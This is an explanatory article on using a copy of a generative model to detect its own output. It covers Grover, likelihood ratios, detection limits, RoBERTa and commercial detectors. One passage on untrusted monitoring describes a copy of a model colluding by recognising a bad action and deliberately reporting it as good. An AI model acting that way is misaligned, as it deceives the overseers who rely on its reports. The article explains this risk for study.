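# Using a copy of an AI model to detect or monitor its own output

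## What does it mean for a model to detect its own output?

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a language model that writes news articles, and reported that Grover was the best detector of its own articles. It told them apart from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best detectors built on other models.

The generator is the model that produced an item, and the detector is the system that decides where the item came from. In self-detection, the two are the same model or copies of it, while in cross-detection the detector is a different model. Researchers have tried self-detection on text, images and audio. In a related practice, one copy of a model monitors another as it works and flags what looks harmful or wrong. The project page *Grover* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) gives the intuition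 behind both practices, which is that a generator is the model most familiar with its own habits and quirks. This is plausible but too vague to test until one specifies what counts as a copy and what the copy has to decide.

### Copies, tokens and probabilities

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest version of Grover had 1.5 billion weights. Developers save the weights from time to time during training, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. Strictly, two programs are copies if they run identical weights. In practice, "copy" can also mean an earlier checkpoint or a version that has been fine-tuned, which means given some extra training for a new task.

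The Grover detector was a copy of the generator only in this looser sense. Zellers and colleagues started the detector from the checkpoint at step 700,000 and took the generator from step 800,000, to keep the overlap between the two small and to come closer to real conditions.

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program generates text by repeatedly picking a token according to those probabilities and adding it to the text. This process is called sampling, and *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020) surveys several rules for it. Always taking the most likely token tends to produce generic, repetitive prose. Sampling from the whole vocabulary occasionally produces a token unrelated to the preceding text.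 A common compromise, top-p or nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, p. Grover's developers mostly used this rule, and set p at 0.96 for the articles they showed to human raters.

Researchers can also run the same calculation on an existing text, whoever wrote it, to get the probability of each token under the model. Suppose the three tokens in a very short text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product, 0.01, is the probability of the whole text. For an article of several hundred tokens, the product becomes too small to work with easily, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In this example, −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30 add up to about −4.61, which is the text's log-probability.

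Longer texts get lower log-probabilities because the sum has more terms. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, reversing the sign and undoing the logarithm. The three-token text has a perplexity of about 4.6, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four or five equally likely tokens at every step. Low perplexity means the model predicts the text well. The largest Grover had a perplexity of 8.7 on real news articles from April 2019 when it was also given the headline, date and other details.

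### Scoring a detector

Many detectors give each item a score, and a person then has to decide how high the score must be for the item to count as machine-made. A detector's AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that it scores a random machine-made item above a random human-made one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives three machine-written essays the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three human essays 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of a machine essay and a human one, the machine essay scores higher in all but one, the 0.4 against the 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

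With a cut-off of 0.6, the detector catches two of the three machine essays but also flags one of the three human essays, a false positive rate of 33%. With a cut-off of 0.75, it still catches two machine essays, and the false positive rate falls to zero. The AUROC is 0.89 in both cases because it measures how well the scores rank the essays, so a teacher can't use it to work out how many honest students would be flagged at a particular cut-off.

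Grover's headline result, 92% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of human and machine articles, does not show how the remaining 8% splits between fakes that the detector missed and real reporting that it flagged. The *Grover* page warns that both kinds of error have serious consequences, and that performance might fall outside the laboratory.

### Four ways to use a copy

In the Grover experiment, the detector called "Grover itself" was a copy of the model that Zellers and colleagues had trained as a classifier. They put a marker at the end of each article and took the model's hidden state at that point, a long list of numbers that the network computes from the preceding text. They fed this list into one additional layer with two outputs, Human and Machine, and trained the resulting classifier on 10,000 labelled articles, half by Grover and half by people.

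A copy can also serve as a detector without any change to its weights, by using the probabilities it assigns to a text. Jawahar and colleagues describe a simple version that researchers tried on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The detector computes the total log-probability of a text under GPT-2 and labels the text machine-written if the result is closer to the average for known machine texts than to the average for known human texts. It uses these labelled examples only to set the threshold.

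One way to detect generated images is to have the generator reproduce a picture as closely as it can, then measure the difference between the original and the copy, called the reconstruction error. The method assumes that a generator reproduces its own pictures more closely than it reproduces photographs, so a small error is a sign that the picture is machine-made.

Another method is to ask the model directly. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots the same instruction to decide whether a text was by a human or a machine and explain why. Each chatbot had also written 1,000 of the texts, so in 15 of the 225 pairings of writer and judge, a chatbot judged its own work. The chatbots were not trained for the task and could not see any token probabilities.

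These methods need very different levels of access to the model. The survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) distinguishes white-box detectors, which have access to the generator's weights, from black-box detectors, which do not. Fine-tuning a copy requires the weights, and scoring a text requires at least the token probabilities. Asking the model whether it wrote a text requires only a chat window, which may be all an outsider has for a company's proprietary model. In that case, only the company can use the kind of detector that did so well for Grover, which is one reason Zellers and colleagues argued for releasing strong generators to the public.

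The differences also limit what any single experiment can prove. A model's probabilities might separate its own texts from human ones quite well even if the model answers at random when asked which texts it wrote. The reverse is also possible. So the claim that a model can detect its own output depends on both the model and the detection method.

### Origin, authorship and conduct

"Detect" can also mean any of three tasks for the copy: deciding whether an item is machine-made, whether this particular model made it, or whether a model's action is harmful or wrong. Discussions of self-detection often don't distinguish between these tasks.

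Grover's classifier and the 15 chatbots judged whether a machine had written a text. Yuan and colleagues let the chatbots answer only "human" or "machine" and never asked them whether a text was their own. Self-detection in this sense means that a model judges its own output, whether or not it identifies the author.

Huang and colleagues call identifying the author "attribution", and they rank it as harder than detection because there are more possible answers. A classifier can be good at detection but poor at attribution. Zellers and colleagues found that a Grover classifier trained on Grover's articles also flagged news written by GPT-2, with 96% accuracy. This helps a platform that wants to catch machine-written news of any kind, but it makes the classifier nearly useless to an investigator who wants to know whether Grover wrote a given article, since the label "Machine" fits GPT-2 just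 as well.

Self-recognition is a model's ability to say whether it wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on it in two ways. In one test, the model answered yes or no to whether it had written a text. In the other, it picked the writer from a list of all ten models. Accuracy on the second test was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for guessing. High accuracy on the yes-or-no test doesn't necessarily show self-recognition, because each model had written only a tenth of the texts and a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time.

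Judging a model's conduct is a different problem from recognizing its output. The operator of a coding agent, a model that edits software and runs commands on a user's behalf, started the agent and has a log of what it did, so the operator knows who wrote a given change before any review begins. The operator wants to know whether the change works or whether it opens a security hole. Recognizing the model's style helps with that only if bad changes also differ in style from good ones.

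*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a Grover classifier could detect answers written by Grover, and whether it could tell the true ones from the false ones. Grover received CNN news stories with a question about each, and the first sentence it produced counted as its answer. People labelled these answers true or false. A classifier trained to separate Grover's answers from human-written ones reached 83% accuracy. The same kind of classifier, trained to separate Grover's true answers from its false ones, reached 71%, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label.

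The 71% accuracy overstates how well the Grover classifier detected falsehood. An answer counted as false if it contained a single false statement, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length got 56%. On false answers of ten words or fewer, the Grover classifier's accuracy dropped to 62%. A volunteer who did the true-or-false task without outside help scored about as well as the classifier. A second volunteer, who could look things up, scored 0.84 on a measure that balances misses against false alarms, compared with 0.71 for the classifier. The comparison is rough because there was only one person in each condition, but it fits the explanation from Schuster and colleagues that the classifier relied on style, and a language model's style doesn't change when what it writes is false, as a person's does when they lie.

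A second test used articles from *The New York Times* in which some statements had been reversed by adding or removing the word "not". The classifier's accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance, when an article had two such changes, and 65% when it had ten.

A current model asked to review a piece of code can work through what the code does, and some do this very well, so a 2019 classifier doesn't show that present models judge content badly. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote repairs for real software problems and then rated whether the repairs were correct. The ratings separated working repairs from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99 when the repair appeared in a fresh conversation, and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same response in which it had written it. Neither result depends on whether the model could recognize its own code. The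 drop suggests that a close tie between judge and author, which might help in tracing a text, can make it harder to find faults in it.

The distinction matters most where developers do not fully trust a model. They may then use a monitor, which is a model that reads another model's actions or reasoning and flags what looks harmful or wrong. *Untrusted Monitoring*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers publish, distinguishes trusted monitors from untrusted ones. A trusted monitor is one whose reports the developers have a specific reason to believe, for example because it is too weak to deceive them. They have no such reason to believe an untrusted monitor, which is usually another copy of the model it watches. An untrusted monitor can understand more complicated actions than a weak trusted monitor can, but it might also collude, which means recognising a bad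 action and deliberately reporting it as good.

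## Why might a generator have an advantage?

Tracing a text's origin is a standard problem in statistics, and statisticians know how the best possible detector would work. It would need two pieces of information, and a copy of the generator provides one of them.

### The ideal detector

Suppose every text comes either from people or from one model. Let P(x) be the probability that a human-written text is x, and Q(x) the probability that a model-written text is x. Flagging x as machine-made adds Q(x) to the share of machine text that the detector catches, and P(x) to its false positive rate. A platform that can tolerate only so many false positives should flag the texts with the highest Q(x)/P(x) first, because they add the most detection for each false positive, and work down until it reaches its limit.

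In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published a proof that, at any given false positive rate, flagging the texts whose likelihood ratio, Q(x)/P(x), exceeds some threshold gives the highest possible detection rate. This result is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the ratio, log Q(x) − log P(x).

A copy of the model can compute Q(x), the probability that the model would write a text x, by adding up log-probabilities, while an outside detector has to estimate it from samples of the model's output. The copy can't compute P(x), the probability that a person would write the same text, because nobody can look that up. It therefore has only one of the two probabilities that the ideal test compares.

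A copy of the generator can compute the generator's output distribution, Q, exactly only under the right conditions. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that Q depends on the prompt, the sampling settings and any later editing. A copy that scores an essay without the prompt that produced it computes a somewhat different Q, and top-p sampling also changes Q by ruling out the least likely tokens.

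### An example with four passages

Suppose that only four passages exist, with these probabilities:

| Passage | P (human) | Q (model) | Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The ideal detector ranks the passages by Q/P, in the order B, C, A, D. Each passage adds to the detector's AUROC its Q multiplied by the sum of the human probability of everything ranked lower and half the passage's own human probability, since a tie counts as half. Passage B contributes 0.30 × (0.95 + 0.025), or about 0.29, and the four contributions add up to 0.684.

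A copy that ranks the passages by Q alone orders them A, B, C, D, and its AUROC is only 0.529, barely better than guessing. Passage A is the model's most probable passage, but people produce it even more often than the model does. With a false positive limit of 5%, the ideal detector flags B and catches 30% of the machine text. The copy has to start with A, can flag it only one time in ten to stay within the limit, and catches 4%.

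Schnell describes a real case of the same error. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written, though people had written all of them. Several early detectors relied on perplexity and treated predictable text as machine-made, and the essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the average fell to 12%, even though the essays now included a machine's edits. The original essays were probable under a language model, but these writers were also likely to write that way.

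In some cases Q is useless by itself. Suppose a language has two tokens and the model picks each half the time. Every ten-token text then has the same Q, 1/1,024, so ranking texts by Q is no better than guessing, even if people only ever use one of the tokens. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) argues more generally that in some simple settings, detectors that use only the model's raw token probabilities perform poorly no matter how much P and Q differ.

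In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved that when a model generates a long text, the logarithm of the text's perplexity must settle near the average entropy of the model's token distributions, a measure of its uncertainty at each step. A copy of the model can calculate both numbers and, if they clearly differ for a long text, rule out the model as its source. A text that passes this test could still be human, since a person might write something equally typical of the model.

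### Estimating the human half

A copy needs information about P from a source other than Q. Q is an attempt to match P, because developers first train a language model to predict text that is mostly human, but using Q for both halves gives a ratio of 1 for every text. For the Grover classifier, the information about P came from real news articles, which Zellers and colleagues assumed a detector could collect without limit.

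Many developers release both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) detect generated text by subtracting a text's log-probability under the base model from its log-probability under the instruction-trained one. They justify this with the theory of reward models, which score how well an answer suits human preferences, but one can also read the base model as a stand-in for P.

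With a pair of small Llama 3.2 models, the method averaged 91.8 on a benchmark whose score combines AUROC with another accuracy measure, compared with 77.5 for the instruction-trained model's log-probability alone. With a pair of Gemma 2 models, the gain was smaller (72.5 to 77.1), and the method did worse than log-probability alone on tests that altered the human texts. The machine texts came from four other models, so the experiment shows the value of the second half of the ratio more than the value of using a copy. Still, the Llama pair had an AUROC of 99.4% on text from Llama 2, an earlier model in the same family, compared with 97.2% across the four generators.

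### The limit set by overlap

A detector cannot separate texts that both sources produce equally often, even if it estimates P and Q perfectly. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between P(x) and Q(x) over all possible texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. For the four passages, the absolute differences are 0.10, 0.25, 0 and 0.15, so TV is 0.25.

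TV is also the largest possible gap between a detector's detection rate and its false positive rate. Flagging only passage B gives rates of 30% and 5%, and no other choice beats this gap of 25 percentage points. If half the texts are machine-made, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, which is 37.5% here.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on AUROC from this:

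AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. The detection rate can't exceed 1 or the false positive rate plus TV. So the curve can't go above a line that starts at a height of TV, rises to 1 and then runs flat, and the area under that line is the right-hand side of the formula. For the four passages, the limit is 0.719. The ideal detector scores slightly less, 0.684, because its curve touches the line only at false positive rates between 5% and 30%. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any human distribution, there is some machine distribution for which a detector reaches the limit exactly.

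Under the formula, good detection appears to require a high TV. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. A school that wants to catch 90% of machine-written essays while flagging only 1% of human-written ones needs a TV of at least 0.89.

Detection is also harder because human writing varies. A developer can sample a model as often as necessary, but as Garland (2026) notes in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, a university with a single essay generally does not know how that student writes. Garland imagines a university where one student in ten writes so much like the model that the total variation distance (TV) between their writing and the model's is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine essays must then flag at least 75% of these students' honest essays, which is 7.5% of all honest essays even if it never flags anyone else's. These figures are illustrative,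 and nobody has measured them for a real student body. A copy of the model faces the same trade-off as any other detector, because the argument depends only on how much the students' writing overlaps with the model's.

### Why longer texts are easier

More text can reduce the overlap. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) splits P and Q into the probabilities of each token given the preceding ones, so the log-ratio of a whole text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Wherever the two sources' probabilities differ, a token's log-ratio averages above zero if the model wrote the text and below zero if a person did, so the total tends to rise with each token of machine text and fall with each token of human text. Chance variation also grows, but more slowly. If the tokens were independent, ten times as much text would widen the gap between the two average totals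 tenfold and the variation only about threefold.

In the four-passage example, the expected log-ratio is 0.38 for a machine passage and −0.30 for a human one. If the detector sees two independent passages from the same source, the total variation distance rises from 0.25 to 0.41, and the ideal detector's AUROC rises from 0.684 to 0.777.

According to *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020), the share of machine texts that the best detector misses falls roughly as e^(−nK), for independent tokens and a fixed false positive rate. Here n is the number of tokens and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) per token of human text. If K is 0.1, e^(−nK) is 0.37 after ten tokens and about 0.00005 after a hundred.

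Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) use the same effect to reply to Sadasivan and colleagues in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. A TV of 0.1 limits AUROC to about 0.6 for a single sample. But with more independent samples from one source, such as the posts of one social media account, the TV between a human-written collection and an AI-generated one approaches 1 exponentially fast. They calculate that an AUROC of ε takes on the order of (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)) samples, where δ is the TV for one sample. Detection is therefore possible for any δ above zero, but halving δ quadruples the number of samples needed.

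Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea and found that a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. Their estimate of the best possible AUROC, based on word sequences in news and Wikipedia passages, rose from 58% for single words to 97% for six-word sequences. Part of this second rise may be an artefact, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample of several hundred passages, whoever wrote them.

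The two results are compatible, as Schnell explains. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the distributions move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence is needed to detect any remaining difference. The latter result is less useful to a teacher with one essay than to a platform with a thousand posts. Chakraborty and colleagues also find that more text is needed when samples depend on one another, as sentences in an essay do. Extra text never makes the ideal detector worse, but without further assumptions its error is not guaranteed to fall to zero. A copy also has to rely on an estimate of P, and if that estimate is consistently wrong in one direction, the error also builds up as the text gets longer.

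### What happens when the generator is perfect

A classifier can learn the likelihood ratio from labelled examples without computing P or Q separately. A proof comes from work on generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). In this method, two networks train against each other: a generator produces items such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an item is real.

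Let s be the discriminator's estimate for an item x. Training rewards it with log s when the item is real and log(1 − s) when it is fake, so x contributes P(x) log s + Q(x) log(1 − s) to the total. This is largest when P(x)/s = Q(x)/(1 − s), which gives

s = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

The formula gives 0.05/0.35, or 0.14, for passage B and 0.80 for passage D. It equals 1/(1 + Q/P), so the optimal discriminator ranks items in the same order as the likelihood ratio, from least to most likely to be real.

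The same optimum applies to any classifier with enough capacity and data, whether or not it shares weights with the generator, so a copy can't beat it. But a copy might need fewer examples to learn how Q differs from P, because its network already computes Q. Zellers and colleagues gave their classifiers only 5,000 Grover articles, few enough that this advantage should matter.

If the generator is perfect, Q(x) equals P(x) for every item, and the formula always gives 1/2. No detector, including the discriminator, can do better than guessing. A copy would still compute Q exactly, but that would not help it determine where an item came from.

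Basic language-model training pushes models towards this point. It minimises the average of −log Q over human text, which Varshney and colleagues show equals a constant plus K, the same divergence that determines how fast detection errors shrink. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the TV between human web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, and found that it was lower for larger models. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into only five groups of tokens, which hides most of the differences a detector might use.

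However, better models do not always write more like humans. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that *DetectGPT*, a method that uses the generator's own probabilities, had high AUROCs even for the largest public models they tested. They suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, might widen the gap between model and human text. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) found that RLHF improved models' performance on two tasks, but also made their output longer, more repetitive and easier to detect. A model can therefore write better than most people and still be easy to detect, because detection relies on any departure from the human distribution, including an improvement.

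A copy has an advantage only if the generator's text differs from human text. If the differences are very obvious, an unrelated detector would find them too, and a copy would add little. A copy should help most when the differences are real but too subtle for an unrelated detector to learn from the available samples.

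## Does a trained copy make the best text classifier?

The main evidence that a trained copy makes the best detector is still the 2019 Grover experiment. The experiment probably favored a copy, because the classifiers had few training examples.

### The Grover experiment

Zellers and colleagues imagined a platform that has plenty of real news but only a few thousand articles from a particular forger, perhaps from an account it has blocked. They gave Grover the headlines and other details of 10,000 news articles from April 2019, later than anything in its training data, and had it write the body text. They added 10,000 articles written by people, then used 10,000 of the 20,000 articles for training, 2,000 for tuning and 8,000 for the final test.

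Grover came in three sizes, here called small (124 million weights), medium (355 million) and large (1.5 billion). Each size served as both generator and detector, with the detector built on a slightly earlier checkpoint. The other detectors were GPT-2, which has Grover's architecture but was trained on general web pages; BERT, a Google model that was trained to fill in missing words and reads text in both directions; and FastText, a much simpler classifier that uses short word sequences. BERT received extra training on news to make the comparison fairer.

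For each pairing of detector and generator, Zellers and colleagues tried six values of p, the sampling threshold, and reported the detector's accuracy at the value where it had done worst in tuning. The table shows this accuracy, in per cent, when the detector judged one article at a time.

| Detector | Weights | Articles by large Grover | Articles by medium Grover | Articles by small Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
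| Grover | 1.5 billion | 92.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Grover | 355 million | 80.8 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| BERT | 340 million | 73.1 | 75.9 | 97.5 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1 | 78.0 | 90.3 |
| Grover | 124 million | 70.1 | 80.0 | 89.2 |
| BERT | 110 million | 67.2 | 76.6 | 84.1 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 66.2 | 71.9 | 83.5 |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8 | 65.6 | 69.7 |

The headline comparison, 92% against 73%, is between the large Grover and a BERT less than a quarter of its size. Among detectors of about 350 million weights, Grover scores 80.8% on the same articles, BERT 73.1% and GPT-2 70.1%, so Grover's lead over BERT shrinks from 19 points to 8. The other 11 points come from replacing the medium Grover with the large one. The medium Grover is a smaller version of the generator and the large one is a copy of it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a copy from the effect of using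 a bigger detector.

But a detector's size also matters. The large Grover detected the medium Grover's articles better (98.5%) than the medium Grover did (91.2%). The small Grover did worse on its own articles than four other detectors, including the bigger BERT and the bigger GPT-2, neither of which is related to it. The claim that "the best defence against Grover is Grover" therefore holds for the family as a whole, but a copy was not the best available detector for two of its three members.

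The best evidence for using a copy comes from comparing detectors of the same size. On the medium Grover's articles, the medium Grover scored 91.2%, 13 points ahead of GPT-2 and 15 ahead of BERT. On the small Grover's articles, the small Grover led both by about 5 points.

Zellers and colleagues also ran a paired test, in which the detector saw a real and a generated article with the same headline and had to pick the generated one. The small BERT beat the small Grover on all three generators, by 80.0 to 77.5 on the large Grover's articles and by 96.2 to 95.7 on the small Grover's own. This test needs no cut-off because the detector only has to rank two articles. The small BERT may therefore have lost the single-article test mainly because its cut-off was in the wrong place.

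Even the 13-point lead has more than one possible explanation. Grover had learned from 120 gigabytes of news, and its perplexity on news articles was more than 5 points lower than that of a GPT-2 of the same size. A detector that predicts news well is better placed to estimate both halves of the likelihood ratio, and it doesn't need to be a copy of the generator to estimate the human half. The experiment had no detector with Grover's design and training data but separately trained weights, which would have shown how much the copying itself contributed. Jawahar and colleagues point out that Zellers and colleagues also didn't test whether BERT is best at detecting text generated by BERT, as it should be if generators are generally best at detecting themselves.

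A copy still needed examples to learn from. When the training set held only a few articles from the large Grover, accuracy was near 50%. Filling the rest of the set with articles from the medium Grover raised accuracy to about 78%. With more than the usual 5,000 articles from the large Grover, accuracy reached 98%.

### Exposure bias and the missing tail

Zellers and colleagues attribute Grover's success to two traces that generation leaves in a text. One comes from exposure bias, the mismatch between training, when a language model always continues human text, and generation, when it has to continue its own. An odd token early on creates a context unlike those in the training data, which makes the next predictions less reliable and further odd tokens more likely.

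Zellers and colleagues computed the large Grover model's perplexity at each position in an article. Articles that Grover wrote by sampling from its whole vocabulary had higher perplexity than human ones, and the gap grew with length. Top-p sampling with p = 0.96 lowered the perplexity and slowed its growth.

But leaving out the least likely tokens creates the other trace. With p at 0.96, a generated article contains no tokens from the tail, the least likely 4% of the distribution, while a human writer can use them. If Grover's probabilities roughly match human usage, each token of a human article has about a 96% chance of falling outside the tail. If we treat the tokens as independent, the chance that a human article of n tokens contains none from the tail is about pⁿ, which is 0.66 for ten tokens, 0.017 for a hundred and about one in 700 million for five hundred. A human article of five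 hundred tokens should contain about twenty tail tokens.

To use this difference, a detector has to locate the start of the tail, which depends on the probabilities the generator assigned at each step. A copy computes almost the same probabilities, so its tail starts in almost the same place. A different model ranks the tokens differently, so some tokens that were likely under Grover fall into that model's tail. Grover's articles then appear to contain tail tokens, which weakens the contrast with human articles.

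The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Detection was hardest when p was between roughly 0.92 and 0.98. Above that range, exposure bias makes the articles easier to detect, and below it, the missing tail does. The hardest value of p for BERT was considerably lower than for a Grover of the same size, which suggests that cutting off more of the tail gave BERT little extra information.

The trained copy also appears to have used this information poorly. A detector that checked every token of a 500-token article against the true boundary would almost never be wrong, yet the large Grover was wrong on 8% of articles. Because the two checkpoints differ, the copy's estimate of the boundary is somewhat inaccurate, and 10,000 labelled articles may be too few to train a classifier to make such a specific check.

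### OpenAI's contrary result

Later in 2019, OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, along with a detector for its output. The detector was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT. RoBERTa does not generate text, and it differs from GPT-2 in architecture and in how it divides text into tokens. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that the detector identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, although the larger of the two RoBERTa models they used had only 356 million weights. RoBERTa also consistently beat a GPT-2 of equal capacity fine-tuned for the same task. They noted that this partly contradicted the Grover result.

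OpenAI's tests also show that a detector can learn the effects of cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens without being able to compute where that tail begins. In top-k sampling, the generator draws only from the k most likely tokens. A RoBERTa model trained on text that the largest GPT-2 generated with k set to 40 recognised new samples of such text with 99% accuracy. Even a simple classifier based on the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 93%. Cutting off the tail makes common words more common, and any detector with enough examples can learn this.

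However, the RoBERTa detector trained on those examples generalized poorly. Its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, on text that GPT-2 had sampled from its whole vocabulary. A RoBERTa trained on top-p text generalized much better, with at least 94% accuracy on the largest GPT-2's output under all three sampling rules.

### Reconciling the two results

Solaiman and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa outperformed GPT-2 because it processes text in both directions, while GPT-2 processes it only from left to right. This can't be the whole explanation, since BERT also processes text in both directions and did worse than Grover in most comparisons.

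Differences in the models compared explain part of the conflict. Zellers and colleagues compared Grover with BERT, while OpenAI compared GPT-2 with RoBERTa, which is stronger than BERT. A GPT-2 of RoBERTa's size is also smaller than the largest GPT-2, so it is not a copy of it. The medium Grover was 10 points less accurate on articles written by a larger Grover than on its own.

The number of training examples probably matters too. OpenAI could generate as much GPT-2 text as it wanted, while the Grover classifiers had 5,000 generated articles each. Jawahar and colleagues found that to reach 90% accuracy on product reviews generated by GPT-2, a RoBERTa detector needed 15,000 examples for top-k text, 50,000 for top-p text and 200,000 for text sampled from the whole vocabulary. Reviews are hard to classify because they are short, so news might require fewer examples. Still, the figures fit the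 idea that a copy needs fewer examples and that an unrelated detector catches up when examples are plentiful.

A later experiment makes even this advantage look less secure. *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained one detector for each of 13 generators, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The detectors were versions of ELECTRA, a model that learns to spot replaced words and does not write text. Each was trained on about 4,000 human news passages and 4,000 generated with p = 0.96, all only about 120 tokens long. On text from the generator it had trained on, a detector was right 94.1% of the time on average.

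These detectors were trained on fewer and shorter examples than the large Grover and still scored slightly higher. The comparison is loose, because some of the 13 generators were weak and Zellers and colleagues had chosen the hardest p for each detector. But it shows that a good unrelated model can learn to detect generated text from a few thousand examples. The weakness of the other models available in 2019 may explain the copy's lead that year as much as any lasting benefit of shared weights does.

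### The right examples

A detector's accuracy seems to depend more on which generators its training examples come from than on which model is trained on them. Pu and colleagues trained 13 detectors, each on text from a different generator, and none worked on all 13 generators. When the detectors voted on each news passage, they averaged 81% accuracy, but only 51% on passages by GPT-4. A single detector trained on a mixture of all the generators' text scored 88%, both on average and on GPT-4's passages. When they removed text by GPT-3 and GPT-4 from the mixture, accuracy on GPT-4's passages fell to 43%, worse than guessing.

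A detector trained on one model's text sometimes worked on a related model's text too. For example, a detector trained on text from the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, did about as well on the 13-billion-weight version as a detector trained on the larger version's own text.

Fine-tuning the generator can break this transfer. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested a RoBERTa detector on social media posts from fine-tuned generators. When trained on text from the generators before fine-tuning, the detector was between 50% and 56% accurate. When trained on text from a closely related model, fine-tuned on the same data by a similar procedure, it was still only around 78% accurate.

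The Grover classifier did well on news by GPT-2, but Jawahar and colleagues cite a later study in which it performed poorly on text from other generators. *Robustness Analysis of Grover for Machine-Generated News Detection* (Gagiano, Kim and colleagues, 2021) also reports that changing a single character could make the classifier fail.

Access to the generator is useful even to someone who never uses it as a detector, because it can generate unlimited training examples of the text the classifier needs to detect. An outsider can get much of this benefit without the weights by paying to use a company's model and collecting its answers, which is how the makers of the leading commercial detectors get their examples.

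### Detectors trained on many generators

Pangram is a commercial detector built on a transformer, the type of network language models also use. Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they trained it in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each human document in the training set, a language model wrote a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length, so that the classifier couldn't rely on topic or length. After a first round of training, they ran the classifier on the rest of the human documents and collected those it wrongly flagged as AI-written. They had language models write mirrors of these documents, added both to the training set and trained again.

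Repeating this process cut the false positive rate on held-out human documents from 2.29% to 0.02%. Emi and Spero also report that Pangram detected more than 99.6% of the text from each of seven models whose output wasn't used in its training. They credit the data and the training method for these results, and don't claim any special relationship between the classifier and the generators.

GPTZero, a competitor, originally relied on perplexity and how much it varied across a text. According to Adam, Cui and colleagues (*GPTZero*, 2026), the current version is also a trained classifier, and its training data includes text from open models and from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each company's own tests rank its product first, so independent comparisons are more informative.

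For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a matching set. With a cut-off of 0.5, the commercial detector Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the generated ones, depending on the generator. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed between 0.3% and 2.9% of the generated ones. A third, Originality.ai, flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

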